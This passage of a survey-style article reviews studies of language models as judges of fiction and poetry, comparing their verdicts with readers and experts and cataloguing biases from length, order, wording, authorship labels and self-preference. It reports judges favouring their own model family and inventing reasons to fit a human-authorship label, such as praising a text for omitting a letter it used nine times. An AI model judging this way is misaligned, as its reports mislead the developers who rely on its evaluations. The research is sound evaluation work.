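Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs to see what voters liked. Winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, sometimes with too many characters for their length, but they rarely lost because of bad grammar.

The researchers also used a statistical method to find features that predicted the winner. Characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue and stories that comment on their own telling all helped. Long explanations of an invented world hurt a story's chances, and first-person narration that stays fixed on the narrator's own perspective hurt them most. These preferences are plausible for a forum where people read quick stories between other posts, but they would be an odd standard for literary fiction, where many admired novels use that kind of narration. A simple model using only these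 features picked the winner 61% of the time, so much of the voting remains unexplained.

Fein and colleagues also cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and they note that jokes, the time of posting and an author's reputation can affect votes. Collecting more pairs from the same forum wouldn't make the voters more representative or remove these other influences.

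LitBench has an agreement ceiling too, because some stories won by chance. Its closest pairs have 14 upvotes against 10. Suppose those are the numbers the two stories would get on average, and that each vote is independent. If both were posted again, the weaker story would still finish ahead nearly one time in five. Real votes probably vary more, since readers can see what others have upvoted.

The ceiling can't be estimated here from how often two readers agree, as it was earlier, because no reader was asked to choose between the two stories, many voters may have read only one of them, and Reddit publishes totals rather than individual votes. The 81% from Wei and colleagues suggests that the ceiling is around 80% or higher. The best trained judges are close to the ceiling if it is 82%, but still have room to improve if it is 95%.

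Vote totals can also hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared the overall ranking of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called, with the individual rankings of 115 active voters. The average Spearman correlation was only 0.04. This figure exaggerates how much readers of fiction disagree, because a ranking based on one person's votes is noisy and the votes cover general conversation as well as writing.

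### Ranking systems and scoring single stories

LitBench tests individual verdicts, so it doesn't show how well a judge would rank several writing systems. An older study, *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024), compared the two tasks directly. It used HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories, most of them written by systems from the era of GPT-2. Three people had rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including coherence, surprise and engagement. Four language models then did the same.

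For single stories, the best model's ratings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.25 with the average human rating. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each system and compared the rankings, tau rose to 0.70, because the model's errors on single stories largely cancelled out over about a hundred stories per system. An individual human rater reached 0.73, though that figure is slightly inflated because each rater's own scores were part of the average.

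The models were also far more consistent than the people. When the best model rated the same stories three times, its consistency ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human raters, on the same scale, ranged from 0.28 to 0.56. Giving the models the human raters' detailed guidelines made the models' ratings match people's less closely.

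The good result for ranking came from an easy test, because the systems differed widely in quality. The best model gave an average rating of 1.5 to one of the weaker systems, 2.6 to GPT-2 and 3.4 to the human authors. The test also covered only about ten systems, so the 0.70 is a rough estimate. Chhun and colleagues found only weak statistical evidence that their best model ranked systems better than an older automatic measure, which scored 0.57.

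## Judges tested against panels of experts

Studies that compare judges with trained readers are far smaller than LitBench. They use between six and a few hundred texts, and their results conflict.

### Stories by professionals and by machines

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2023, using the 48 stories their experts had judged with 14 yes-or-no tests. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which had written 36 of the stories, apply the same tests. Each model had to list evidence from the story, such as details that appeal to the five senses, before answering yes or no. The researchers compared each answer with the majority answer of three experts.

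Kappa averaged close to zero for all three models. The experts agreed with one another far better than that, so their disagreements don't explain the models' low scores. GPT-4 scored above 0.2 on two of the 14 tests, but that could be luck, because with only 48 stories a judge answering at random could pass 0.2 on as many as one test in twelve. For a couple of the tests, the researchers also showed the models examples of experts' answers, which made no real difference.

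Those models are long out of date. In *Literary Language Mashup*, Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the same 48 stories. Their questionnaire was different, covering interpretation, technique and commercial appeal. All three models gave the *New Yorker* stories the highest average, between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. GPT-4's stories came next, and those by GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 came last.

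The experts had also put the *New Yorker* story first, in 89% of their rankings. Among the AI stories, they preferred Claude's, which they ranked second almost twice as often as GPT-4's. The newer judges therefore matched the experts on the easy comparison, between human and AI stories, but not on the harder one, between the AI stories. Training data may have contributed to the match on the easy comparison, because the magazine published its stories between 2020 and 2023 and the models could have been trained on them.

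### Poems sorted by where they appeared

The most favourable result for automated judges comes from poetry. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used three groups of 30 poems. The first group came from *Poetry*, one of the field's most prestigious magazines, the second from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and the third from a beginners' section of an online forum, where the poems had received no positive feedback.

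This study classed poems as good, medium or bad by where they had appeared, without having an expert panel read them. The standard of quality therefore depended on magazine editors, who had chosen the poems in two of the groups but not those in the third.

The judges were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. When they saw one poem at a time and had to name its group, Claude was right on 60% of the poems and GPT-4o on 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. They did much better when they ranked 15 poems at once. The researchers averaged the rankings from 100 such sets, in which each poem appeared about 17 times. Claude's averaged ranking for quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the three groups, and GPT-4o's had 0.82. A ranking would have a correlation of 0.87 if 16 of the 90 poems were placed in a neighbouring third of the list and the rest were placed in the right one.

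General readers had rated the same poems for quality in an earlier study. Their ratings correlated at −0.33 with the groups, and they tended to like the forum poems best. This fits the finding by Kaufman and colleagues that students and published poets hardly agreed about poems.

The three groups are far apart, and the data doesn't rank the poems from *Poetry* against each other. The judges may also have seen some of the published poems in training. The study is good evidence that a judge can recognise the kind of poem that a prestigious magazine prints, but it doesn't show whether the judge would choose well from an editor's shortlist.

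### Judges that side with general readers

In another study, the gap was even wider, and the judges got the order backwards. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, collected stories of about five sentences from 60 people and 60 language models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The researchers removed stories that were too short or too long, which left 431.

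The experts, two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, rated every story. Ninety-six general readers, recruited online, rated 273 of the stories, with five readers per story. The automated judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The table shows average creativity ratings out of 5.

| | Stories by people | Stories by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| General readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
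| Judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The judges favoured the AI stories even more strongly than the general readers did. Both groups gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words and lower ratings to stories that differed most from others written from the same three words. The experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from the others, and the number of distinct words hardly affected their ratings.

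How much each group read may explain part of this. The AI stories shared many phrases, such as "in the heart of the", which appeared 33 times. The experts read all 431 stories and could grow tired of such phrases, while the general readers saw about 14 each. A judge that reads one story at a time can't detect that the same idea appears in 20 others. If originality matters, it may help to show the judge several stories together, as in the poetry study.

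The experts' preference is also open to question. They had to guess whether a person or a machine had written each story, and they were right 94% of the time, so some of their low ratings may reflect a dislike of AI writing. Two psychology students are also a small and unusual panel for fiction. Still, a developer who trusted the automated judges would have concluded that the models were more creative than the people, when the only trained readers in the study thought the opposite.

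### Very short texts in Spanish and Persian

Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues also tested judges on Spanish microfiction, or very short stories. Five literature professors with PhDs had rated six texts by three human writers, from a beginner to an author of published books. The researchers then told five language models, including Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to act as experts and answer the same questions.

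The professors' ratings averaged 2.6 out of 5, and the models' about 3.8. Krippendorff's alpha between a model and a professor ranged from −0.52 to 0.58, depending on the text and the pair, and was often negative. The paper concludes that models can't replace human judges, though they can give an editor a first impression.

That conclusion may be slightly too harsh. The models and the professors both gave their highest ratings to the two texts by the published author, so the low alphas may partly reflect the models' tendency to rate texts higher than the professors did, though six texts are too few to tell.

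In a second experiment, sixteen members of a YouTube channel for literature enthusiasts rated six microfictions written by AI, and sixteen models rated the same texts in the role of enthusiasts. The members' ratings averaged about 2.5, and the paper describes the models' ratings as close to 5. But it also reports average gaps of only 0.1 to 1.0 points for individual models, which is hard to reconcile with ratings close to 5. The professors read only human texts and the enthusiasts read only AI texts, so the study can't show which group's ratings the models match more closely.

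The Persian study is larger. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used 200 short literary texts, often a single sentence, on themes such as longing and despair. People wrote half of them and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five graduate students, all native speakers, scored each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities, as did seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

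The table gives the average Spearman correlation between a judge's scores and the students' average. The last column is the agreement ceiling, based on the reliability of the students' average.

| Quality | Human texts | AI texts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
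| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The students often disagreed with one another, which lowers every figure, but that doesn't explain the results for emotion and attractiveness. The judges reached more than half of the possible correlation for originality, but about a tenth for attractiveness, which is probably the closest of the six criteria to what most people mean by good writing.

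The better results are also less impressive when compared with a simple count of the different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the". This count had a correlation of 0.67 with the students' ratings for elaboration, and on the human texts it clearly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall. A user may therefore not need a language model to measure how much detail a sentence contains.

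Modarres and colleagues tried to improve the judges by giving them scored examples, taking the majority vote of three models, and having three models debate. None of these methods helped consistently.

*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, reported strong agreement between a judge and human readers of Persian literary texts. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the earlier paper used an intraclass correlation, which, like Cronbach's alpha, is higher for the average of several raters than for one.

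### Three of 150 original plots

A percentage can also mislead. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on 300 plot summaries. It labelled the 150 written by people as creative and the 150 written by language models as uncreative. The judge scored each plot from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a plot counted as original if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality.

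| | Human plots | AI plots |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes as original** | 3 | 0 |
| **Judge rejects** | 147 | 150 |

The judge passed only 3 of the 300 plots, and all 3 were human. Its precision, the share of the plots it passed that were human, was therefore 100%, but its recall, the share of the 150 human plots that it passed, was 2%. Its accuracy was 51% (153 of 300), about what guessing would give, because it rejected nearly every plot and half of them were not human.

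The judge rejected almost every plot, so it looks like it was guessing if you read only its accuracy and infallible if you read only its precision. Rejecting all 300 plots unread would give an accuracy of 50%. The perfect precision is based on only three plots, and a judge that was right just half the time when it passed a plot would still get all three right one time in eight.

Much of the failure came from the pass mark of 4, which hardly any plot reached. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the human plots an average score of 2.69 and the AI plots 2.02. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Lu and colleagues report, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about 76% of the time, and a pass mark of about 2.4 would sort roughly 70% of the plots correctly.

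The label "creative" meant only that a person had written the plot. To check the labels, graduate students chose the more creative example in 30 pairs from each of the study's three datasets. They agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so the judge's estimated 76% doesn't look bad, although the students' figure also covers other kinds of text.

### When judges agree with each other

Some researchers treat agreement among automated judges as evidence that the judges work. In *Evaluating Creativity*, Kim and Oh (2025) found that models agreed with one another far more than people did, and describe the models' evaluations as consistent and objective. They used 200 stories by English teachers and 200 by GPT-4. Eight readers with postgraduate degrees in English literature scored each story from 1 to 3 on six criteria.

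The eight artificial raters were a single model, run either at eight levels of randomness or in eight roles, such as editor or journalist. Kim and Oh measured the share of stories that all eight raters scored the same. For fluency, GPT-3.5 in its eight roles reached 96%. The human readers reached 2% at most.

A human panel is very unlikely to do well on this measure. If each reader independently gave a story its most common score 60% of the time, all eight would do so on fewer than 2% of the stories. One model playing all eight roles can do well very easily, because it is closer to a single reader repeating an opinion than to a panel.

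Judges can agree completely without their scores showing which stories are better. In its eight roles, GPT-4o gave all 200 of GPT-4's stories the top score for elaboration, which is 100% agreement. At least two of those stories broke off in the middle of a sentence.

Agreement between different models is slightly better evidence. *SAGE* (2026), a method for rating the deeper meaning of stories, reports a correlation of 0.78 between GPT-5-mini's and Claude Sonnet's scores on 30 stories. This suggests the scores don't depend heavily on one company's model. But models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese writing, found correlations above 0.5 among five judges and treats them as a sign of possible shared bias.

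The clearest warning comes from the five-sentence stories. The three automated judges were more consistent than the two experts, with a reliability of 0.86 to 0.94 compared with 0.62 to 0.90, but they preferred the stories that the experts thought worse.

Measuring agreement among judges and experts together can hide a judge's disagreement with the experts. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) compares judges with three human experts in several ways. One treats the judge as a fourth panel member and calculates agreement among all four. Three of the six pairs of raters then contain no judge, so if the experts agree well with one another, the overall figure can look acceptable even when the judge doesn't agree with any of them.

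### Why the results conflict

Automated judges' results depend heavily on how much the texts differ in quality. Poems from *Poetry* are easy to tell from those on a beginners' forum, but the matched pairs in *Beyond Correctness* were much closer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that eleven professional evaluators scored these texts for creativity, style and emotional effect after eight hours of training. A pair was included only if its scores clearly differed and at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text. Fourteen prompted judges picked the preferred text only 54% of the time on average, and the best result was 69%.

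A wide range only helps if the judge and the experts apply the same criteria. The experts' ratings of the human and AI five-sentence stories were far apart, and so were the judges', but the judges gave higher ratings to the group the experts rated lower.

Length may matter as well, but these studies can't separate it from the age of the models. The *New Yorker* stories and their imitations averaged 1,400 words, and the judges that failed on them were the oldest. Newer judges mostly read poems, paragraphs or single sentences.

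Some direct evidence suggests that newer models are better judges. When Sawicki and colleagues gave three successive versions of GPT-4 the same poems one at a time, the correlation with the groups rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then to 0.62. But in the Persian study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge overall, ahead of the newer GPT-5, and *Beyond Correctness* found almost no relation between a model's reasoning ability and its accuracy as a judge.

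Comparing texts usually seems easier for a judge than scoring them one at a time, but the results depend on what the judge compares them with. Ranking 15 poems together worked well. When Modarres and colleagues had judges compare each Persian text with a random one on the same theme, the results were less reliable than plain scores and changed with the comparison text. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhu and colleagues instead adapted the 14 story tests so that the judge scores each story against a high-quality reference.

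*RAVEL* (2026) suggests that a good reference can help a lot. Its 36 annotators, all with a background in writing, rated texts by language models, and the judge then had to pick the higher-rated text in each pair. It was right on 88% to 92% of pairs, depending on the task, and the reference mattered more than any other part of the set-up. Without the rubric, the judge's score fell to between 72% and 78%. These figures seem to rest on about 50 pairs per task, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points. Some tasks were also more constrained than writing a story. A model that fills a gap in an existing text has fewer good options, so a reference is a better guide.

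Judges also do well when the question has a fairly clear answer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge matched the human readers' combined verdict 89.9% of the time on traits such as genre, tone and whether a story was complete. The readers matched each other 91.6% of the time. Those figures are weak evidence that the judge can recognise a good story. Tutone and colleagues, for example, found almost no correlation between a judge and human readers on how surprising a story was.

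Models also differ in which standards they treat as important. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models how much each of 26 standards matters when judging creativity. People use all 26. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast treated 20 as important. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated only 12 as important and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 11, and both concentrated on novelty.

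The models and three trained people then rated 1,103 ideas for solving practical problems. Ratings from the two models with the broadest standards had correlations of about 0.5 with the people's average, and those from the two with the narrowest had correlations of 0.41. Averaging the ratings of all six models gave a correlation of 0.50, no better than the best model alone. The study tested ideas rather than stories, but such differences between models could plausibly explain why two research teams might test "a language model" on the same texts and reach different conclusions.

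The meaning of "expert" varies just as much. The experts were novelists and literary agents in one study, literature professors in another and two psychology students in a third. The Persian panel consisted of graduate students whose literary training isn't given in the paper. Artists and psychologists disagreed about children's collages in Amabile's early work, and these panels might disagree about stories too. No study has had several of these panels read the same texts, so nobody knows how much of the conflict between studies comes from the automated judges and how much from the panels.

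### The strongest models are untested

Nearly all of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. No published study appears to compare Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 with a panel of experts as judges of fiction or poetry. These newer models may be much better than the judges described here.

The closest recent evidence concerns academic prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote sections of research papers, and the same two models then compared these with the sections human researchers had published. The judges favoured the AI version in 64% to 85% of cases, depending on which model wrote the section, which model judged it and how the comparison was scored.

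The paper treats this as a failure because it assumes that a good judge should prefer expert human writing. That is a reasonable starting point, but published prose isn't always better. In the experiment with imitations of famous authors, expert readers preferred the excerpts by fine-tuned AI. The researchers also adjusted their rubrics until the judge scored a set of human-written sections higher, and the new preference carried over to papers they hadn't used for the adjustment. The rubrics may now reward better writing, or they may reward whatever makes human prose recognisable. Only readers who don't know who wrote each section could tell which of these is true.

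## What sways a judge: source, length, order and wording

A judge that prefers AI text may be recognising better writing or responding to something readers don't care about. Researchers try to tell which by hiding the author's name, or by varying one thing at a time and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Human and AI stories without names

In August 2026, Tutone and colleagues published a blind comparison of 200 short stories. They drew 100 at random from r/WritingPrompts. Five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 for other prompts from the same forum. People and an automated judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities.

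The human raters were 115 volunteers, from professors to people with no connection to a university, and nine in ten were native Italian speakers. They gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. They could read each story in English or Italian. A language model had translated the human stories, so some volunteers may have read versions worded partly by the model. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had written none of the stories. The table gives average ratings for five of the eleven qualities.

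| | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People rated the AI stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity. The other differences, including the one for creativity, could easily be due to chance. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story full marks on six of them.

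The judge's ranking of the human-written stories also matched people's ratings poorly. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on a story's length and detail.

### How much of this is bias

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge was strongly biased toward AI stories. Their evidence is weak for overall creativity but stronger for novelty and surprise. For overall creativity, people rated the AI stories 0.11 points higher than the human ones, and the judge rated them 0.10 higher. The judge's difference was statistically significant because its scores hardly varied, and it couldn't have been much larger because the human stories already averaged 4.90, near the top of the scale. On novelty, people rated the AI stories 0.15 points higher, and the judge rated them 0.70 higher. On surprise,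 people slightly favored the human stories, while the judge favored the AI ones.

The low correlations are also hard to interpret because the judge's creativity scores barely varied. It gave every AI story a 5, so no correlation could be calculated for them. The human stories averaged 4.90, as they would if 90 of them got a 5 and the other ten got a 4. In that case, even if those ten were the stories people liked least, tau could reach only about 0.45, because the other 90 would be tied. The actual tau was 0.23, about half of that.

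The volunteers' average ratings were noisy as well. If the volunteers agreed with one another no better than the students who rated stories for Kaufman and colleagues, even a perfect judge would have had a tau of only about 0.3. But crowding at the top of the scale can't fully explain the judge's weak agreement with people. Its scores for the human stories varied widely on novelty and on usefulness (how well the story fits its prompt), yet neither set of scores correlated significantly with people's ratings.

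The prompt may have caused much of the crowding. It defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality, which a competent story can easily offer. Lu and colleagues told their judge to be a rigorous reviewer and to give a 5 for originality only to exceptionally creative plots. That judge's average scores for film plots stayed below 3. The model and the texts were also different, so the prompt isn't the only possible reason for the lower scores.

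In that study, the judge preferred the human plots to the AI ones, which shows that judges don't always favour AI text. Annotators agreed, finding the human plot more creative in 88 of the 100 pairs they compared.

Newer judges have done better than Llama at scoring stories one at a time. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) used mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to score stories by six open models. The average scores fell between about 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5, well below the maximum. On a sample of 100 stories, the Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and the average scores of three volunteer readers was 0.63 for structure, 0.62 for craft and 0.44 for originality. The readers agreed so little with one another that the highest possible correlation for structure and craft was probably about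 0.7. All the stories were by AI, so the study can't show whether these judges favour AI stories over human ones.

Pairwise comparison also avoids the ceiling, because the judge has to choose, but it isn't a sure remedy. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues had a judge compare 30 pairs of stories for creative quality. The judge kept the same preference in 83% of pairs when the order was swapped, but it agreed with a human reader in only 40%, with ties allowed (kappa 0.08). This estimate of agreement is very rough, because it rests on 30 pairs with one reader each.

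Even a judge's real preference for AI text is an error only if the readers it represents prefer the human text. The Italian volunteers leaned toward the AI stories on ten of the eleven qualities, so the judge mostly exaggerated a preference they already had. Marco and colleagues cite a study in which general readers preferred AI poems to Shakespeare's, and another in which critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's. A judge that preferred the AI text would match the readers in the first study but not the critics in the second. Experts can also come to prefer AI text, as they did when fine-tuned models imitated famous authors.

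### Predictable prose

Llama had written none of the stories, so it wasn't favouring its own work. Judges may instead reward text they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how well it predicted a whole text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely words. Models tend to choose words that models rate as likely, so their text usually has low perplexity.

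Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own writing because it is more predictable to them. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on, grouped them by the difference in perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to the judge), and compared how often judges and human voters chose each answer. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written it.

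Tutone and colleagues found a similar pattern in stories. The judge tended to give higher scores on all eleven qualities to stories with lower perplexity, meaning those it could predict more easily. The link was strongest for novelty and originality. People also tended to rate such stories higher, perhaps because predictable prose is easier to follow, but the link was weak. Among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores had almost no link to perplexity, though nearly all of those stories had full marks.

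Other results fit this explanation less well. The AI plots that Lu and colleagues used were no more predictable than the human ones (average perplexity was 7.4 for the AI plots and 7.0 for the human ones). In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in English and Chinese, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge still favoured English when perplexity was equal. Predictability is probably one influence among several.

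In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation without any prose. Ten models each picked 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, repeated this 30 times, and then scored their own and one another's selections. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. But models that picked well got high scores from nearly every judge, and some judges gave higher scores overall. After the researchers adjusted for both and left out two judges that each gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time, the average preference for a model's own selections fell to about zero.

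Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against the predictability explanation, because each model has recognisable habits of selection and its own choices should have been the most familiar to it. That argument is weak for fiction, because a test in which every model uses the same sentences can't detect a preference for predictable wording.

### A judge's own family

Judges may also favour text by their own model or its close relatives. This is hard to prove with fiction, since a model that writes well should rate its own work highly. In the chatbot study by Wataoka and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with voters 94% of the time when they preferred its answer and only 42% when they preferred the other model's. But voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of those pairs, so some of its losses were probably due to chance, and even an unbiased judge would have disagreed with many of them.

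Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a computer can check, such as a ban on commas. When a text broke a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to miss the fault if they had written the text. The bias was much worse in pairwise comparisons than when judges scored texts separately, so switching to pairs to avoid crowded scores may increase self-preference.

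On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted systems' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias was much smaller in the closest evidence to fiction, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compared judges' verdicts on written feedback about stories. Relative to the other judges, the Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6, while the Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8.

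It makes sense to choose a judge unrelated to the systems under test. That won't remove a general preference for AI prose, as Llama's scores suggest.

### Naming the author

Labelling a text as human or AI writing can change a judge's verdict substantially. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested this with 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each piece, and 556 people and 13 language models judged which version better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose the AI version.

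| | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by about 14 points and models' choices by 34. Each of the 13 models was more biased than people were on average. The effect was about as strong with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and swapping the labels shifted their choices by 26 points.

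The models showed no preference for GPT-4's versions when the texts were unlabelled, which is further evidence that judges don't always favour AI text. When labels were added, the models favoured the versions labelled as human-written.

The judges' stated reasons changed with the authorship labels. One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models chose that version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% when the label credited a person. One model praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when they thought a human had written it. In the Cockney exercise, models described Queneau's phonetic spelling as a deep commitment to the accent when the label was correct, and as caricature when it was false.

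Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two texts, once with true labels and once with the labels reversed. When both explanations discussed whether the texts kept to a formal rule, the model switched which text it favored on that point in 30% of cases. When both discussed clarity, it switched in 9%. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is sound.

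A label can change a judge's score even when it names no one. When Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story ingredients was "your own selection" rather than another language model's, the average score rose by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. Anyone running a judge should remove bylines, model names and stock openings such as "Here is the rewritten version" from the texts it scores. A judge that scores revisions of its own drafts shouldn't be told that they are its own.

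### Length

Readers often prefer longer texts too, so a judge's preference for length is an error only to the extent that it exceeds theirs. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, judges favoured longer replies by 17.3% and people favoured them by 12.9%.

Researchers can remove length as a clue before testing a judge, as Fein and colleagues did by debiasing the LitBench pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, the texts in each of the professional evaluators' pairs were also similar in length, and prompted judges did little better than chance on them. Judges may therefore rely on length when it differs, but these pairs may also have been harder to judge. A more direct test is to pad a good story with redundant sentences and check whether its score rises.

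### Order and wording

The effect of order depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used general questions rather than fiction, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be luck.

Ranking a whole list at once can produce the opposite effect. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) had models rank texts by how humorous they were. Qwen 72B put the first text in last place in 67% of lists, and Llama 70B did so in 39%. If each list held five texts, one for each level of humour in the study, chance would give 20%. When the texts mixed humour and persuasion, Qwen's figure fell as low as 4%, so an order effect measured on one task may not hold for another.

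The order of items in the rubric matters even when a judge scores one text at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour score options in certain positions, and that the order of the criteria also affects their scores. Reordering the rubric changed which text came top on 15% to 41% of prompts, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of several drafts.

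The wording of the question can matter as much. Lu and colleagues asked a judge whether solutions to practical problems were conventional, and then whether they were unconventional. About a fifth of the verdicts contradicted each other. Some of that may be randomness, because when they ran 20 cases three times each, the judge answered consistently on only 40%.

Changing the wording of the text itself had less effect in one small test. Lu and colleagues gave a judge the same film plots as told by three websites, and the average scores were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65. They count this as an inconsistency, but the gap is small compared with the usual variation between plots, so the judge seems to have responded mostly to the plot, as it should.

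### Which errors cancel

When a judge compares two writing systems, what matters is whether an error affects both equally.

| Error | Effect on a comparison of two systems |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes on single texts | Shrinks as the number of texts grows |
| Scoring everything too high | Cancels, unless scores crowd at the top of the scale |
| Favouring the text in a certain position | Cancels if every pair runs in both orders |
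| Favouring longer texts | Cancels only if both systems write at similar length |
| Favouring text labelled as human | Disappears if the user removes the labels |
| Favouring one system's style, or the judge's own family | Doesn't cancel |

It is harder to say whether the rubric's wording makes a comparison unfair. Giving the judge the same prompt for both systems is fair in one sense, but a prompt that stresses vivid detail will help whichever system writes more of it. Running several versions of the prompt shows whether the ranking depends on the wording.

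A judge's bias for or against one system's style doesn't shrink with more texts. Suppose readers prefer system A's story on 55% of prompts, but the judge's bias toward system B's style lowers A's win rate by ten points, to 45%. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a careful user would call the result uncertain. With 10,000, the margin is about one point, and the wrong ranking looks conclusive.

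In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in scientific writing. Experts compared literature reviews written by people and by nine AI systems, and the researchers used their roughly 3,000 judgments to produce a ranking. The rankings from ordinary automated judges had a Spearman correlation of only 0.47 with the experts' ranking. After the researchers calibrated a judge on the experts' preferences, the correlation rose to 0.79.

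Adding judges helps only if they don't share a preference. A user needs expert verdicts on texts from every system in the comparison to find an error tied to one system. If the judge overrates one system by half a point and another by two points, the user can't trust the ranking until they have corrected for the difference.

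## How published projects have validated their judges

Few projects have readers check texts from every system that the judge compares. More often, people read the output of one or two systems, or none, and the project relies on the judge for the rest.

### Nine students and one system's stories

In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models write better science fiction when they criticise one another's drafts. They compared one model writing alone with four set-ups in which several models work together. In their own method, the models comment on each other's first drafts but revise without seeing each other's revisions. GPT-4o suggested 200 prompts, and the researchers chose and edited 100 of them. Each story was about 300 words long. The judge, also GPT-4o, scored every story three times, from 0 to 5, on five qualities, including character depth and world-building.

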